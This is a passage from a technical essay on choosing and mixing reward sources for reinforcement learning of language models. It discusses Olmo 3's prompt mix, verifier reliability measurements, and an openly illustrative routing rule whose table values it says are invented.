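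Outside training, *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts correctness labels and reward-model scores on one scale to rank 18 leading models. It gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and uses the same abilities to fit both kinds of data. When the researchers replaced their own reward model with a less accurate public one, the ranking stayed very close to one based on correctness alone, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 in three subjects.

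Li and colleagues present this as evidence that correctness labels stabilize noisy preferences, and the labels did stabilize them. But the combined ranking predicted only 59% to 61% of preferences on new questions, while a ranking based on the public reward model's scores alone predicted 67% to 78%. The less noisy correctness labels had largely determined the combined ranking. If the same happened in training, a developer might see steady progress in mathematics and miss that the chat reward was having little effect.

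### Mixing subjects in one run

Developers also have to decide how much of each type of prompt to include. *Olmo 3* used about 105,000 prompts to train its reasoning model, with 29% each for mathematics and precise instructions, 22% for code and 20% for chat. The developers chose these proportions after training on individual datasets for 500 to 1,000 steps to see which helped most.

They found that mixing protects abilities that a single reward would damage. When they trained only on precise instructions, higher scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows such instructions, came with lower scores on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge chat answers. With the full mix, the model did about as well on IFEval and kept its AlpacaEval score.

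The mixed run also earned less training reward in each subject than a run on that subject alone, but it did no worse on tests. The Olmo 3 paper suggests that mixing reduces overoptimization. That may be right, but a mixed run also spends fewer updates on each subject, which would by itself lower the training reward.

Mixing doesn't always prevent losses. For a related model, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the final stage of reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 35.2% to 67.8%, while the AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7 to 59.8. The score fell even though the Instruct models' prompts also included chat.

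The mix of prompts can change unintentionally during training. Olmo 3's algorithm drops any prompt whose answers all earn the same reward and samples another to replace it. Answers often tie when they are graded pass or fail, but rarely when a judge scores them on a fine scale. If a developer samples equal numbers of mathematics and chat prompts, and all the answers tie on 60% of the mathematics prompts but on none of the chat prompts, mathematics will make up only 29% of the prompts that remain. Refilling each subject separately would prevent this.

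Adding a subject to a model's training can limit its performance on another. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports training a 13-billion-parameter model, from an earlier generation of Olmo models, on a mix of school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with constraints. The model scored lower than expected on school mathematics. A later run on competition mathematics alone produced higher scores on both kinds of mathematics, though some of that improvement could have come from the extra training, since the runs followed one another.

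Another option is to train on each area separately. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes training five specialist models, for areas such as software engineering and web search, and then teaching a single model to imitate them. Because each specialist trains on only one area, differences in reward scale can't make one area dominate another at that stage. The developer still has to choose a good reward for each area, and the final model can pick up any bad habit a specialist learns.

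### Does any developer route by measurement?

None of these systems is reported to choose a verifier by a measured index of verifiability. They choose by subject label, type of instruction or whether a reference answer exists. Leading closed laboratories publish little about their reward systems, so one of them may use such an index privately.

Several developers measure some property of each prompt, but for purposes other than choosing how to grade it. The closest example is *Olmo 3*, which sampled eight answers per prompt for one set of chat prompts and used F1 to measure how much each answer overlapped with the reference answer. It discarded prompts with an average below 0.1 or above 0.8 to remove noisy and overly difficult ones. But low overlap can also mean that a prompt has many good answers. A developer could send such prompts to a judge that grades without a reference answer instead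 of discarding them.

*Kimi K2.5* shows that a large training run can use a measurement to adjust the reward formula for each prompt. In alternating phases of training, it withholds the reward from answers over a length limit, but only on problems where the model's average accuracy is above a threshold. However, accuracy measures how hard the problem is for the model, not how reliable the verifier is.

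Developers probably rely on subject labels because estimating J for each prompt would be expensive. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, a developer can estimate a J of about 0.8 to within 0.08, but doing this for each of Olmo 3's prompts would require about 21 million answers with known correct verdicts. A subject label is free and often points to a reasonable verifier.

### A rule based on agreement, cost and delay

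Measuring groups of similar prompts would be affordable. With 20 groups, 200 answers each comes to 4,000 verdicts. The following rule is only an illustration, and its thresholds are arbitrary:

- If the outcome takes more than a day to arrive, use similar past events whose outcomes are known.
- If a correct answer exists, use the cheapest verifier with a J of at least 0.8.
- If no correct answer exists, use a pairwise reward model, provided that experts agree on the better answer at least 65% of the time.
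- Leave out any group that meets none of these conditions.

Apart from the 71% agreement that Lv and colleagues measured for research reports, the values in this table are invented.

| Group of prompts | Delay | J of rules | J of model with reference | Expert agreement | Reward source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems with whole-number answers | None | 0.97 | 0.90 | – | Rules |
| Physics problems with formulas as answers | None | 0.55 | 0.88 | – | Model with reference |
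| Forecasts for next year | One year | 0.99 | – | – | Rules, on past events |
| Research reports | None | – | – | 71% | Pairwise reward model |
| Jokes | None | – | – | 54% | None |

The measurements differ between mathematics and physics because the answers take different forms. A developer who chose by subject label might use the same checker for both. The choice also depends on the developer's budget. In a run with 5.3 million verdicts, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, a verifier that costs a tenth of a cent per verdict adds $5,300, while one that costs ten cents adds $530,000. If only the expensive one reaches a J of 0.8, the developer might train on fewer physics problems or improve the rules.

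The rule could fail if a group's average hides prompts with faulty answer keys, or if experts agree because they share a bias. Leaving out jokes may also make the model less funny, since training on other subjects can damage abilities that aren't rewarded.

The measurements can also go out of date as the model changes. A developer who re-measures J during training might find that the physics checker's J has fallen from 0.88 to 0.75 and switch to another verifier. The same answer could then earn a different reward from one step to the next. If two verifiers have similar J values, random measurement error could make the system switch back and forth, so it should switch only when the difference is clear.

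Some problems are easy to find before training. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), a study of agents that must follow rules in tasks such as banking and travel, recommends running the untrained model's attempts through the checker to see whether it blocks actions that the task requires. Of the 71 successful attempts in that study that appeared to break the rules, 26 had only triggered faulty refusals by the checker. *Reward Engine* (2026) tests its reward against counterexamples, rechecks earlier cases after each repair and then keeps the reward fixed while it is in use. Fixing the reward avoids the switching problem, but the developer has to watch for flaws that the model's attempts expose later.

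A developer could test whether measured routing is worth the effort by training two copies of a model on the same prompts, assigning verifiers by subject label for one and by measurement for the other. Both runs should have the same budget for verdicts, including the cost of the measurements, and judges not used in training should score the results.
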